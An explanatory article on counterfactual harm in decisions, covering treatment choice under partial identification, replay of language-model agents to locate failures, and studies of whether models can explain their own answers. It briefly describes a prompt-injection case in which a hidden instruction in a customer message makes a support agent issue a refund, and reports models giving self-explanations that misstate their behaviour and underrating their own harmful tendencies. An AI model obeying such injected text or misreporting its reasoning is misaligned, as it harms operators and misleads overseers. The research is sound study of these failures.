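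The proof uses pairs of environments with the same outcome rates but different overlaps between outcomes. In the example, the second environment could be one where the two treatments have swapped mechanisms. Survival rates are the same in both environments, so the objective ranks the treatments the same way, and in one of the environments it permits the more harmful choice.

An agent avoids this failure if it subtracts a penalty of λ times the expected harm from the average utility. But to calculate the harm, it must know which of the two worlds it is in, and the outcome data are the same in both. The theorem therefore shows that avoiding harm requires causal knowledge, but not how an agent could get it. Doctors who prefer the first treatment must know something about how the treatments work.

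Penalising risk in general does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another example, an AI assistant manages an investment of $80 for Alice, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, although the trade always leaves Alice better off. Instead, it reduces or cancels the investment, because the trade leaves the market risk unchanged. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade only if λ, the weight it gives to harm, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

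### A drug dose chosen to limit harm

Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, with no drug as the default. They used a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the largest average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below that would reduce the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average improvement by only 2 per cent.

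The harm was already small before the 90 per cent reduction. Under the model's published parameters, about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse on 19.3 mg than on no drug.

Even that figure depends on the model's assumptions about noise. One noise term describes how strongly a patient responds to the drug, and another covers all remaining variation. The second term has the same value at every dose, so it cancels out when the researchers compare the same patient on and off the drug. A model that drew this term afresh for each dose would fit the trials equally well but give a higher count of harmed patients.

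Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the largest harm consistent with the data when the causal model is unknown. In the running example, that harm is 40 per cent, so switching is worth −0.3 if harm counts double.

### When other records settle the question

Extra information can narrow the range enough to decide. For example, the records of the earlier operator, who could see the conditions, showed that in at least 40 per cent of cases action 1 works and action 0 does not. Switching every case to action 1 would therefore harm at least 30 per cent. If harm counts double, the switch would be worth between −0.3 and −0.2, so an agent that cannot see what the operator saw should keep action 0.

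The sensor example supports the opposite choice. In easy conditions action 1 always succeeds, so switching harms nobody. In hard conditions switching harms at most 10 per cent and has a net gain of 10 points, so its value is never below zero even if harm counts double. The operator's records and the sensor readings could not both be true of the same machine, but either would be enough to decide whether to switch, while the two success rates alone are not.

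Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making*, recommend basing medical decisions on trial results combined with records of patients who chose their own treatment. In their invented example, a trial finds that a drug raises survival from 21 to 49 per cent for both men and women. Among men who chose for themselves whether to take it, 70 per cent survived, so at least 70 per cent of men would survive with the drug, without it, or both ways. The two trial survival rates add up to exactly 70 per cent, so no man would survive both ways. The drug therefore saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent. The women's records imply that it kills no women. A doctor who gave extra weight to harm could reasonably treat men and women differently, even though the trial shows the same average benefit for both.

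### The case against

Philip Dawid would limit causal analysis to the effects of interventions, and he also opposes basing decisions on counterfactual harm. He and Stephen Senn call the approach "dangerously misguided". They would choose the treatment with the best expected outcome for patients with the same recorded characteristics, because a trial can estimate that outcome. Sarvet and Stensrud object that nobody has direct evidence that groups such as "patients whom only the new treatment would cure" exist. In their view, a regulator who relies on such groups imposes "an unverifiable metaphysics" on everyone else.

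In the running example, a hospital that keeps action 0 to avoid harm is certain to lose 10 cures in every 100 patients. Nobody can identify the patients this spares from harm, and under the nested model there are no such patients.

Gelman and Mikhaeil add an example from Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the player's utility function counts being saved by the second gun half as much as being saved by the first. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 6/42 chance that the first gun would kill the player and the second would not, and a 5/42 chance of the reverse. Half of 6/42 is less than 5/42, so a player who maximizes this utility chooses the first gun, which is more likely to kill.

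Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the utility is absurd for this game but could be reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial or impose cash bail. Out of every 42 people, bail would prevent 6 from being rearrested and cause 5 others to be rearrested. A judge who thinks it worse for the state to cause harm than to fail to prevent it might choose release, even though slightly more people would be rearrested.

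This is a good defence of the judge's values, but the decision still depends on the assumption of independence. The same rearrest rates are consistent with bail causing anywhere from 0 to 6 in 42 people to be rearrested. If the true figure is below 1 in 42, the judge should impose bail.

### Are such preferences consistent?

Sawant and Stensrud argue that counterfactual preferences can go round in a circle. Koch and colleagues construct a similar case with three treatments, each with three equally likely health scores:

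- Treatment A gives 2, 4 or 9.
- Treatment B gives 1, 6 or 8.
- Treatment C gives 3, 5 or 7.

Suppose a doctor compares treatments in pairs by asking which would more often have been better for the patient, and treats their outcomes as independent. With three treatments, it can happen that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who would pay a little for each switch to the better treatment could then keep switching and paying forever.

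Koch and colleagues answer that the doctor cares about more than the patient's final score. If a full description of the result includes what the other treatment would have done, then "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" are different results, and the doctor's preferences are no longer circular. They prove that preferences over such full descriptions can satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, but accept that preferences over the scores alone can still be circular.

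That concession matters for a doctor who offers treatments in pairs, because the patient experiences only the score. A fixed default, as in the definition by Richens and colleagues, avoids the difficulty. The agent then compares every treatment with the same alternative, so each treatment has a single value and the ranking cannot be circular. But an agent with a consistent ranking may still be unable to tell whether switching is worth +0.1 or −0.3.

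### Preferences whose value the data determine

Some preferences take counterfactual outcomes into account and still have an identified expected value. In earlier work, Koch and Imai proved that this holds for every possible population only if the utility is additive. For a decision d, with y₀, y₁ and so on as the outcomes under each action, the utility must have the form

u(d; y₀, y₁, …) = u₀(d; y₀) + u₁(d; y₁) + …

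Each term depends on one action's outcome, so its average depends only on how often that action succeeds. According to the 2026 paper by Koch and colleagues, a decision-maker who uses this form must be indifferent to how the outcomes of different actions overlap, as long as each action's success rate stays the same. In the running example, the decision-maker must treat the nested and offset models as equally good.

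A utility that gives extra weight to harm is not additive. Suppose switching from the old treatment to the new one is worth 0 for a patient whom both would cure, 0 for one whom neither would, +1 for one whom only the new treatment would cure, and −2 for one whom only the old treatment would. If the utility were additive, the first two values would have the same sum as the last two, because each pair contains one success and one failure of each treatment. Here the sums are 0 and −1. They match only if harm counts exactly as much as help, so an agent that requires an identified value has to give up the extra weight.

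With only two actions, every additive utility leads to the same choices as some ordinary utility that ignores counterfactuals. With three or more actions, an additive utility can lead to choices that no ordinary utility would. For instance, the choice between A and B can depend on how often C would have succeeded, which would suit someone who dislikes passing over a treatment that usually works. The choice still cannot depend on whether C would have succeeded in the cases where A failed.

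### Choosing within the range

An agent that keeps the extra weight on harm needs a rule for choosing an action when the causal models compatible with its data disagree. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) derives several such rules as thresholds on success rates. The table applies them to the running example, with harm counted double and a standard treatment that cures 50 per cent of patients.

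| Rule | Lowest cure rate at which to switch | Choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case loss compared with keeping the old treatment | 75% | Keep |
| Smallest maximum regret | 67% | Keep |
| Smallest worst-case loss compared with switching everyone | 50% | Switch |

The first rule is cautious in the same way as pessimistic value iteration. Keeping the old treatment is worth 0 by definition, and switching could be worth −0.3, so the agent keeps the old treatment. The last rule measures losses relative to switching everyone, so switching everyone cannot lose anything, while keeping the old treatment could lose 0.1. The advice to prepare for the worst is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the baseline for measuring losses.

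Regret is the shortfall from the best choice in whichever model is true. The agent's regret is at most 0.1 if it keeps the old treatment and at most 0.3 if it switches, so an agent that minimises its maximum regret keeps the old treatment. The two cautious rules can still lead to different choices. If harm counts 1.4 times as much as help, switching is worth between −0.06 and +0.1. The agent then keeps the old treatment under the first rule, but switches to the new one if it minimises its maximum regret.

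The agent may not need an exact weight for harm. If harm counts less than 1.25 times as much as help, switching has a positive value in every compatible model, and all the rules recommend it. If harm counts ten times as much, the first rule requires the new treatment to cure 95 per cent of patients.

Randomising can reduce the maximum regret further. If the hospital gives the new treatment to a random quarter of patients, its regret is at most 0.075, compared with 0.1 for keeping the old treatment. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a broad class of problems in which the data do not fully determine a treatment's effect. When that ambiguity is severe enough, every rule that minimises the maximum regret sometimes randomises. They also find that maximising the worst-case outcome can mean ignoring the data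 altogether, which is a serious objection to that rule.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a program can learn these rules from ordinary records, because the worst-case loss depends only on success rates among patients with the same recorded characteristics. They applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The recommended policy changed substantially with the weight on harm and the choice of comparison. Limiting the largest possible share of patients harmed meant accepting a larger possible share whom the policy failed to save.

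### When the success rates are uncertain too

Hidden confounding adds another difficulty, because the value of the default is then uncertain as well. From the records of the operator who took action 0 on 70 per cent of attempts, action 0's success rate when imposed could be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent, and action 1's from 27 to 97 per cent. Even an agent that gives harm no extra weight then has to choose a rule:

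- For the best worst case, it should take action 0, because 63 is more than 27.
- For the best possible result, it should take action 1, because 97 is more than 93.
- For the smallest maximum regret, it should take action 0, which could fall short by 34 points, while action 1 could fall short by 66.
- If it departs from the default only for a guaranteed improvement, it should keep whichever action is the default, because the ranges overlap.

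*Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) compares these rules and finds similar disagreements in American survey data on education and wages. The rules were used to decide which young men would earn more if they continued their education beyond high school. For one of them, the best-case rule recommended continuing, while the worst-case and regret rules recommended stopping. Cui concludes that no rule is best by every standard, and that making the same decision for everyone can sometimes turn out better than tailoring decisions to each person. Choosing a rule is therefore a value judgement that someone should make openly.

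### Leaving the choice to a person

An agent can also report the range and let a person decide. In the running example, it could tell the hospital that the new treatment cures 10 more patients in every 100, but that between 0 and 40 in every 100 would be cured by the old treatment and not by the new one. A doctor may know whether the two treatments work in the same way, which would make the nested model more likely. The hospital can also decide how much weight to give to harm. Koch and colleagues say this choice belongs to the decision-maker, not the statistician. If nobody has either kind of knowledge to add, the person must guess, just as the agent would have. Deferring also has a downside, because patients continue to receive the old treatment until someone decides.

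Some decision aids give a person a shortlist of possible answers. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that require people to choose from the list. Such a system causes harm when someone who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the list.

If the list omits the right answer, everyone who would have been right without the system is harmed. Straitouri and colleagues assume that when the list includes the right answer, removing wrong options never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Under that assumption, the harm rate is the share of cases in which people are right without the system and the list omits the right answer. Developers can measure this rate before anyone uses the system, but no experiment can test the assumption.

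A weaker assumption, which an experiment can test, is that removing wrong options does not lower people's average accuracy. This gives a range for the harm. The lower end is the same as before. The upper end adds the cases in which people are wrong alone and the list includes the right answer, because the number of people misled by such a list cannot exceed the number who were wrong without it. Straitouri and colleagues report that this range is often wide.

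Under the stronger assumption, they tested shortlists on images obscured with noise, using 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone. On the noisiest images, people were right about 77 per cent of the time without help. Every setting that removed options caused some harm. The settings that made people most accurate caused harm in more than 1 per cent of cases, so a hospital or court with a 1 per cent limit would have to accept lower accuracy. A larger set of answers, from 2,751 people who had used the shortlists, showed the same trade-off.

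## Can replay show which step made a language-model agent fail?

In the examples so far, nobody could record the noise, because it came from a patient's body or the state of the ground. In a language-model agent, software generates part of the noise. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program called the sampler picks one using a random number generator. A developer who controls the sampler can save the random numbers in a log, so abduction for this part of the agent only requires reading them back. The developer can then change something in the run and use the same numbers again.

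### Reusing the noise behind a text

In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) save the state of the random number generator at every token. To find out what the model would have written if one word had been different, they replace the word and generate the rest from the saved states. An ordinary rerun would also keep the text before the edited word, but would draw new random numbers after it.

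In their main example, the small open model Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. The researchers changed her name to Maeve. An ordinary rerun soon turned into a different story. With the saved noise, the text stayed the same for more than a sentence, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did, so the name change alone made the sad ending happy. When the researchers instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words changed.

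The method can also reveal a bias that doesn't show in a model's ordinary output. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records, in which men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

If nobody saved the noise, an analyst has to infer it from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (2024) by assuming a Gumbel-max sampler and drawing random numbers that would have produced the observed words. They use the method to study changes to the model itself, such as an edit meant to make the older model GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Only 55 per cent of the regenerated sentences about the museum mentioned Rome as its location. The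 edit also had side effects. In one sentence, it moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and changed its founder to a pope.

### Why the form of the sampler matters

Gumbel-max is one of several ways to draw a token. Another is inverse transform sampling, the earlier model with ordered segments, one for each token. Both methods produce any given text with the same probability, so it's impossible to tell from the output which one was used, but the same edit can change their outputs differently. Chatzi and colleagues tried both and found that texts regenerated with inverse transform sampling differed more from the originals, though they were still closer to the originals than ordinary reruns were.

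Ravfogel and colleagues prove that Gumbel-max is the only choice for samplers that add an independent random number to each token's score, draw all these numbers from one distribution and pick the token with the highest total. If there are more than two tokens and the result matches the model's standard probabilities, which are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the random numbers must follow a Gumbel distribution. The theorem does not rule out inverse transform sampling, which adds nothing to the scores. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to its long use in research on human choices.

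A developer can learn the sampler's form by reading its code. If the saved numbers come from the sampler that actually ran, the answer is then identified. Someone who has only the text must assume a mechanism, as an analyst must with hospital records.

Even with the right sampler, "the same noise" becomes less meaningful as the replay diverges from the original. Each saved number belongs to a position in the text, so if the replay contains one extra word, every later number applies to a different word. The program still gives a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on how the programmer matched numbers to positions.

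### Comparing what actions mean

Comparing tokens can also mislead, because the same token can stand for different actions in different scenes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a text game that sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. To estimate what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, we replay the choice in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Token-level methods make the recorded token more likely in the replay, so they treat a cautious choice as evidence for a reckless one.

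Pona and colleagues add a variable for what an action means in its context, such as whether it is courageous. Their method infers the noise behind the recorded meaning and uses it to work out how likely each meaning is in the new situation. It then chooses among the actions with the resulting meaning in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. In the lion scene, this favours the two cautious options. The method needs only samples from the model, so it also works without access to the model's internals.

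In one test, the researchers altered GPT2-XL so that it wrote biographies of women instead of men, and checked whether the person's most likely profession changed as a side effect. In another, they replaced the last token of a prompt and checked the main emotion in the text that followed.

| What should stay the same | Model | Changed, abstract method | Changed, token-level method |
|---|---|---|---|
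| Profession | GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

When another language model chose the categories, the abstract method still did better, but its rates rose to between 12 and 41 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because the method is designed to preserve whichever feature the analyst selects. Pona and colleagues prove that its counterfactuals average out to the agent's ordinary behaviour whichever feature is selected, so that behaviour can't show which feature to use. An analyst who classified the agent's actions by whether it stayed on the path, for example, might make a different prediction about the lion. The analyst has to choose a feature instead of a noise mechanism, though that choice may be easier to discuss.

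### This run, or runs like it?

A developer with a failed run may want to know whether that run would have succeeded if the agent had acted differently at step 5. This is a counterfactual, and answering it requires keeping the noise after step 5 the same as in the original run. The developer may instead want to know how often the agent succeeds when it continues from step 5. This is an interventional probability, and each rerun should use fresh noise.

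Suppose the two actions in the running example are calls to two web services. If the developer restores the state just before the choice and forces each action many times, the reruns only reproduce the two success rates, which do not determine whether action 1 would have made the failed run succeed. If software had generated all the noise and the developer had saved it, the developer could find out with a single replay using action 1.

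Reruns with fresh noise are enough to improve an agent or decide when to abandon an attempt. The fixed-noise question matters more for assigning responsibility for a particular failure.

### Redrawing one step at a time

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses fresh noise to look for the step that caused a failure. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The support agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The agent made the decision at the second step, though a developer might blame the third, where it issued the refund.

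To test a step, the program keeps all earlier steps as recorded, has the model choose again at that step and lets the agent finish. It repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad. The developer can also force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

Once the agent has chosen again, the recorded later steps may no longer make sense, so the agent has to repeat those too. This can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose only the second of three steps matters, and the agent gets it wrong half the time. Rerunning from step 1 prevents half of the failures, because the agent gets another try at step 2. Rerunning from step 2 also prevents half, and rerunning from step 3 prevents none. Shah's rule selects the latest step at which choosing again has a statistically detectable effect, which here is step 2.

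A weakness of this rule is that its answer can depend on the number of reruns. With enough reruns, even a tiny effect at a later step becomes detectable, so the supposed cause moves towards the end of the run.

The rule also identifies only one step, although some failures require two mistakes. In one of Shah's test cases, the agent fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when rerun. Rerunning from the first step prevents 91 per cent of failures, and rerunning from the second prevents 70 per cent. These figures add up to 161 per cent, so they cannot be each step's share of the failures.

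Shah therefore also computes Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result. If the agent reruns both steps, it fails 9 per cent of the time. Holding one step at its recorded mistake raises this to 30 per cent, and holding the other as well raises it to 100. Each step adds 21 points if it is held first and 70 if it is held second, so its Shapley value is the average, 45.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 91-point increase. The program's estimates were 44 and 45 points.

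Shah tested both methods only on artificial models with known answers. Such tests can reveal that a method is wrong in principle, but not how well it works on a real agent.

### Reading the transcript instead

In most failure analysis, a person or a language model reads the transcript and names the step that went wrong, without rerunning the agent. The usual benchmarks score these answers by how often they exactly match a labelled step.

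| Source | Test | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| *AgenTracer* | Reasoning models of 2025 | Generally below 10% |
| *DeFA* | Step-by-step prompting on the Who&When benchmark | 22 to 27% |
| Xu and Gao | Three general models on part of *Who&When Pro* | 56 to 59% |

The first row is the starting point that *AgenTracer* (2025) reported. The second comes from *DeFA* (2026), where the same method came within three steps of the label in about 60 per cent of cases. The newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro* (2026), has 12,326 failures. Its labels are more reliable because its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error.

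The higher scores in the last row come from an easier test. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 and o3 in 56.3. But a simple classifier that read each step on its own found every error from its wording. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error, so looking for the last step with reasoning was enough to find it.

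Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error to see which models had relied on this clue. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most 9 percentage points. Smaller models trained on the benchmark's labels, which had scored almost 100 per cent, lost between 31 and 99 points. A high score on these runs is therefore poor evidence that a model can find errors in ordinary failures.

### Does the labelled step change the outcome?

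Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared reading an agent's transcript with rerunning the agent. They gave a coding agent real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and selected 47 failed runs on problems that it sometimes solved. For each run, they restored the state at many different steps, let the agent continue with new randomness and recorded how often its solution passed the benchmark's tests. For example, if the success rate falls from 40 per cent before a step to 10 per cent after it, the step reduced the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Each failure needed about 331 reruns.

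Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, read the same transcripts. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest measured fall in the chance of success. This is a harsh test, because the reruns often cannot identify that step. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the correct step only 28 per cent of the time. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually, and no single step accounted for half of the loss.

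A better test is whether the success rate fell at all at the step a model had named. It did not fall for 66 per cent of the labels. Shen and colleagues generally used 16 reruns on each side of a labelled step, so they could have missed small falls. But only 4 of the 95 different steps they tested this way showed a fall of 20 percentage points or more.

The largest drop in success rate tended to come early, typically when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate dropped from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Nothing in the output of such a search looks like an error. In 35 of the 47 failures, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first change to the code.

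These differences matter to a system that decides when to abandon an attempt and start again. In a calculation from the measured rates, abandoning a run once a new attempt was clearly more likely to succeed raised expected success from 44 to 57 per cent. Abandoning it at the step a model had labelled as the mistake lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the newest models also labelled mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. The calculation favours the measured rates because it assumes that a system using them never interrupts a run that would have succeeded. But Shen and colleagues also made 240 real new attempts, and 39 per cent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if the original runs had continued.

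These are all success rates for one agent with a limited number of steps. They show where its chance of success fell, but not whether a particular failed run would have succeeded with a different action and the same noise.

### Is the replay faithful?

A rerun is informative only if it starts from the state the original run reached. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands and compared the output and changed files at every step. They could reconstruct 74 per cent of the runs and dropped the others, so their results leave out programs whose output varies unpredictably.

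A snapshot can seem complete when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tool calls fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added noise. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored each one in a new process with the same random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random numbers. They then compared what followed each restored snapshot with the original run. The table shows how many of the snapshots led to a different result.

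| How they restored the run | 5% of tool calls fail | 20% of tool calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the recorded steps from the start | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot and seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot and position in the random sequence | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots did not record how many random numbers the run had used. Suppose the original run had used twelve, so the thirteenth decided whether its next tool call failed. A copy restored with the same seed restarts the sequence from the first number, so its next call may succeed where the original call failed.

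Five copies of the same snapshot matched one another at all 24 points because they all restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. A developer who compared the copies only with each other would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. The check has to include the original run or a faithful reconstruction of it.

The error can reverse the answer about this particular run, because the copy uses different random numbers. Different random numbers do no harm when the developer is estimating how often reruns succeed. Reusing the same ones does, because five identical copies provide no more information than one rerun.

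Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment also shows why comparing final results is not enough. The script retried failed calls until they worked, so its final grade was the same in every replay, even when the pattern of tool failures differed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure how much such differences would affect a language-model agent, which might change its plan after a failed call.

### What recording leaves open

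Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers. The user usually can't save the sampler's random numbers, and sending the same request again may produce different text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to one hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. When they controlled the system that ran the model, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, but Shah explains a known technical reason for such differences. Rounding errors vary with how many requests a server processes together, so even a setting that removes deliberate randomness does not guarantee the same output. A user can still estimate how often reruns succeed if the company has not changed the model since the original run.

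Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that hidden states, irreversible operations and changing external services also limit what a replay can compare. A developer cannot unsend an email or restore an earlier stock price. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for this reason, and their results apply to a real service only if it would have responded as the simulated one did.

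Editing an agent's transcript does not undo its actions. Suppose an agent deleted a customer's record by mistake. If a developer removes the deletion from the transcript but does not restore the record, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen without the mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise restoring a state from before the mistake to measure its full effect.

People's reactions to the agent are the hardest part to replay. Suppose a support agent can either refuse a refund or offer a voucher. In a randomised trial, 50 per cent of customers stay after a refusal and 60 per cent stay after a voucher. One customer received a refusal and left. The developer has saved every random number the agent's software used and can reproduce the message it would have sent with the voucher. But the chance that this customer would have stayed after a voucher could still be anywhere from 20 to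 100 per cent, because no log records the random factors that determined the customer's reaction.

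## Can an AI system's own account or past behaviour show what it would have done?

To replay an AI system's decision, an investigator needs a working copy of the system and of the situation it faced. Without these, the investigator can ask the system what it would have done, or infer this from its behaviour in other situations. The unknown causal model is then the model of how the system makes choices.

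### Asking a model what would change its answer

Suppose a language model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks the model what change would lead it to predict a low risk, and it replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. Researchers call this kind of answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such explanations on seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models used two to four facts per case to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. The researchers first had each model answer for every possible combination of these facts, so they knew where its answers changed. They then asked each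 model to edit each case so that the model would have given the opposite answer.

The table shows averages over the seven models. An edit is valid if the model gives the opposite answer when given the edited case in a new conversation. The overshoot is how much further a valid edit went than necessary, as a share of the largest possible distance between two cases.

| Task | Valid, any edit allowed | Overshoot | Valid, smallest edit requested | Overshoot |
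|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 13% | 36% | 2% |
| House price | 96% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 36% | 27% | 2% |

When the models could make any edit, they usually made one so large that it was bound to change the answer. To get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46 per cent of the time. Such edits reveal little about what mattered in the original case. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit, most edits were too small to change the answer, so a doctor who relied on one would usually be wrong about how the model would behave.

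Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's answers were stable enough to predict, since 91 per cent of its failed edits on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. The reasoning models could also compare distances almost perfectly. But the researchers read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's written reasoning and found no attempt to predict its own answer. Explicit instructions to make that prediction raised the share of valid edits only from 21 to 23 per cent.

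### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and judged how one sentence related to another. Each model then made a small edit to the text that was meant to change its own answer. Every doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points.

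This does not contradict the earlier study, which found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its results. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text an edit kept, but they could not know the smallest edit that would have worked. Their film task was also easier in one respect, because replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change almost any competent classifier's answer, so a model can succeed without any information specific to itself.

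They also asked the model to identify the key evidence for its answer before it edited the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. Readers would probably have found these explanations more convincing, although they were less accurate.

### Does a model know anything special about itself?

An explanation can be useful even if it does not name an exact threshold. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), other language models tried to predict how a model would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing that model's explanation of its original answer. Across 18 models, the explanations reduced prediction errors by 11 to 37 per cent.

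Most of this benefit did not depend on self-knowledge, because an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer provided around nine tenths of it. The remainder suggests that models have some private information about themselves, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model can predict itself better than others can without being aware of its own processing.

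Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose to let the car continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models for broader predictions, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if a user objected, and compared these with measured behaviour in nine evaluations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly with the measured rates.

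| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

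The models' predictions seem to reflect how AI assistants tend to behave, but little of how the models differ from one another. When working from a description, the models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, although the comparison could have missed a small improvement.

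### Checking the answer

The doctor can check the model's claim about what it would have predicted for a blood pressure of 110 by entering the edited record in a new conversation. That method can't show whether the patient would have stayed healthy with a lower blood pressure, because that concerns his body and his past.

A model can give different answers to the same input, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) advises against relying on a single run. The doctor should repeat the test to see how often the edit changes the answer.

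The test shows what the model does with the edited record, but not why. It also requires an input that someone can write down, so an evaluator who wants to know what an agent would do after months of running a hospital may have to rely on the agent's behaviour so far.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an agent's behaviour can reveal. They assume the agent chooses whatever its internal causal model predicts will work best. Its "beliefs" are the probabilities this model implies, regardless of the agent's actual computations. They call an agent grounded in an environment if its beliefs about the effects of its actions there are correct.

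In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is also either 0 or 1, affects the result. The AI has learned exactly how often each combination of blood pressure and result follows each treatment. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at 1. Which treatment will the AI choose for these patients?

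Two causal models, A and B, fit everything the AI has learned. Both divide patients into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance. Each cell below gives the result of treatment 0, then treatment 1.

| Type of patient | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | Held at level 1, model A | Held at level 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | fails, works | fails, works | fails, works |
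| 2 | 0 | fails, works | fails, fails | works, fails |
| 3 | 0 | works, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| 4 | 1 | works, works | works, works | works, works |
| 5 | 0 | fails, fails | fails, works | works, fails |
| Success rate | | 40%, 60% | 20%, 80% | 80%, 40% |

An AI with either model chooses treatment 1 in the original environment. With the second drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1, but differ about the other three types because the AI has never seen those patients at that level.

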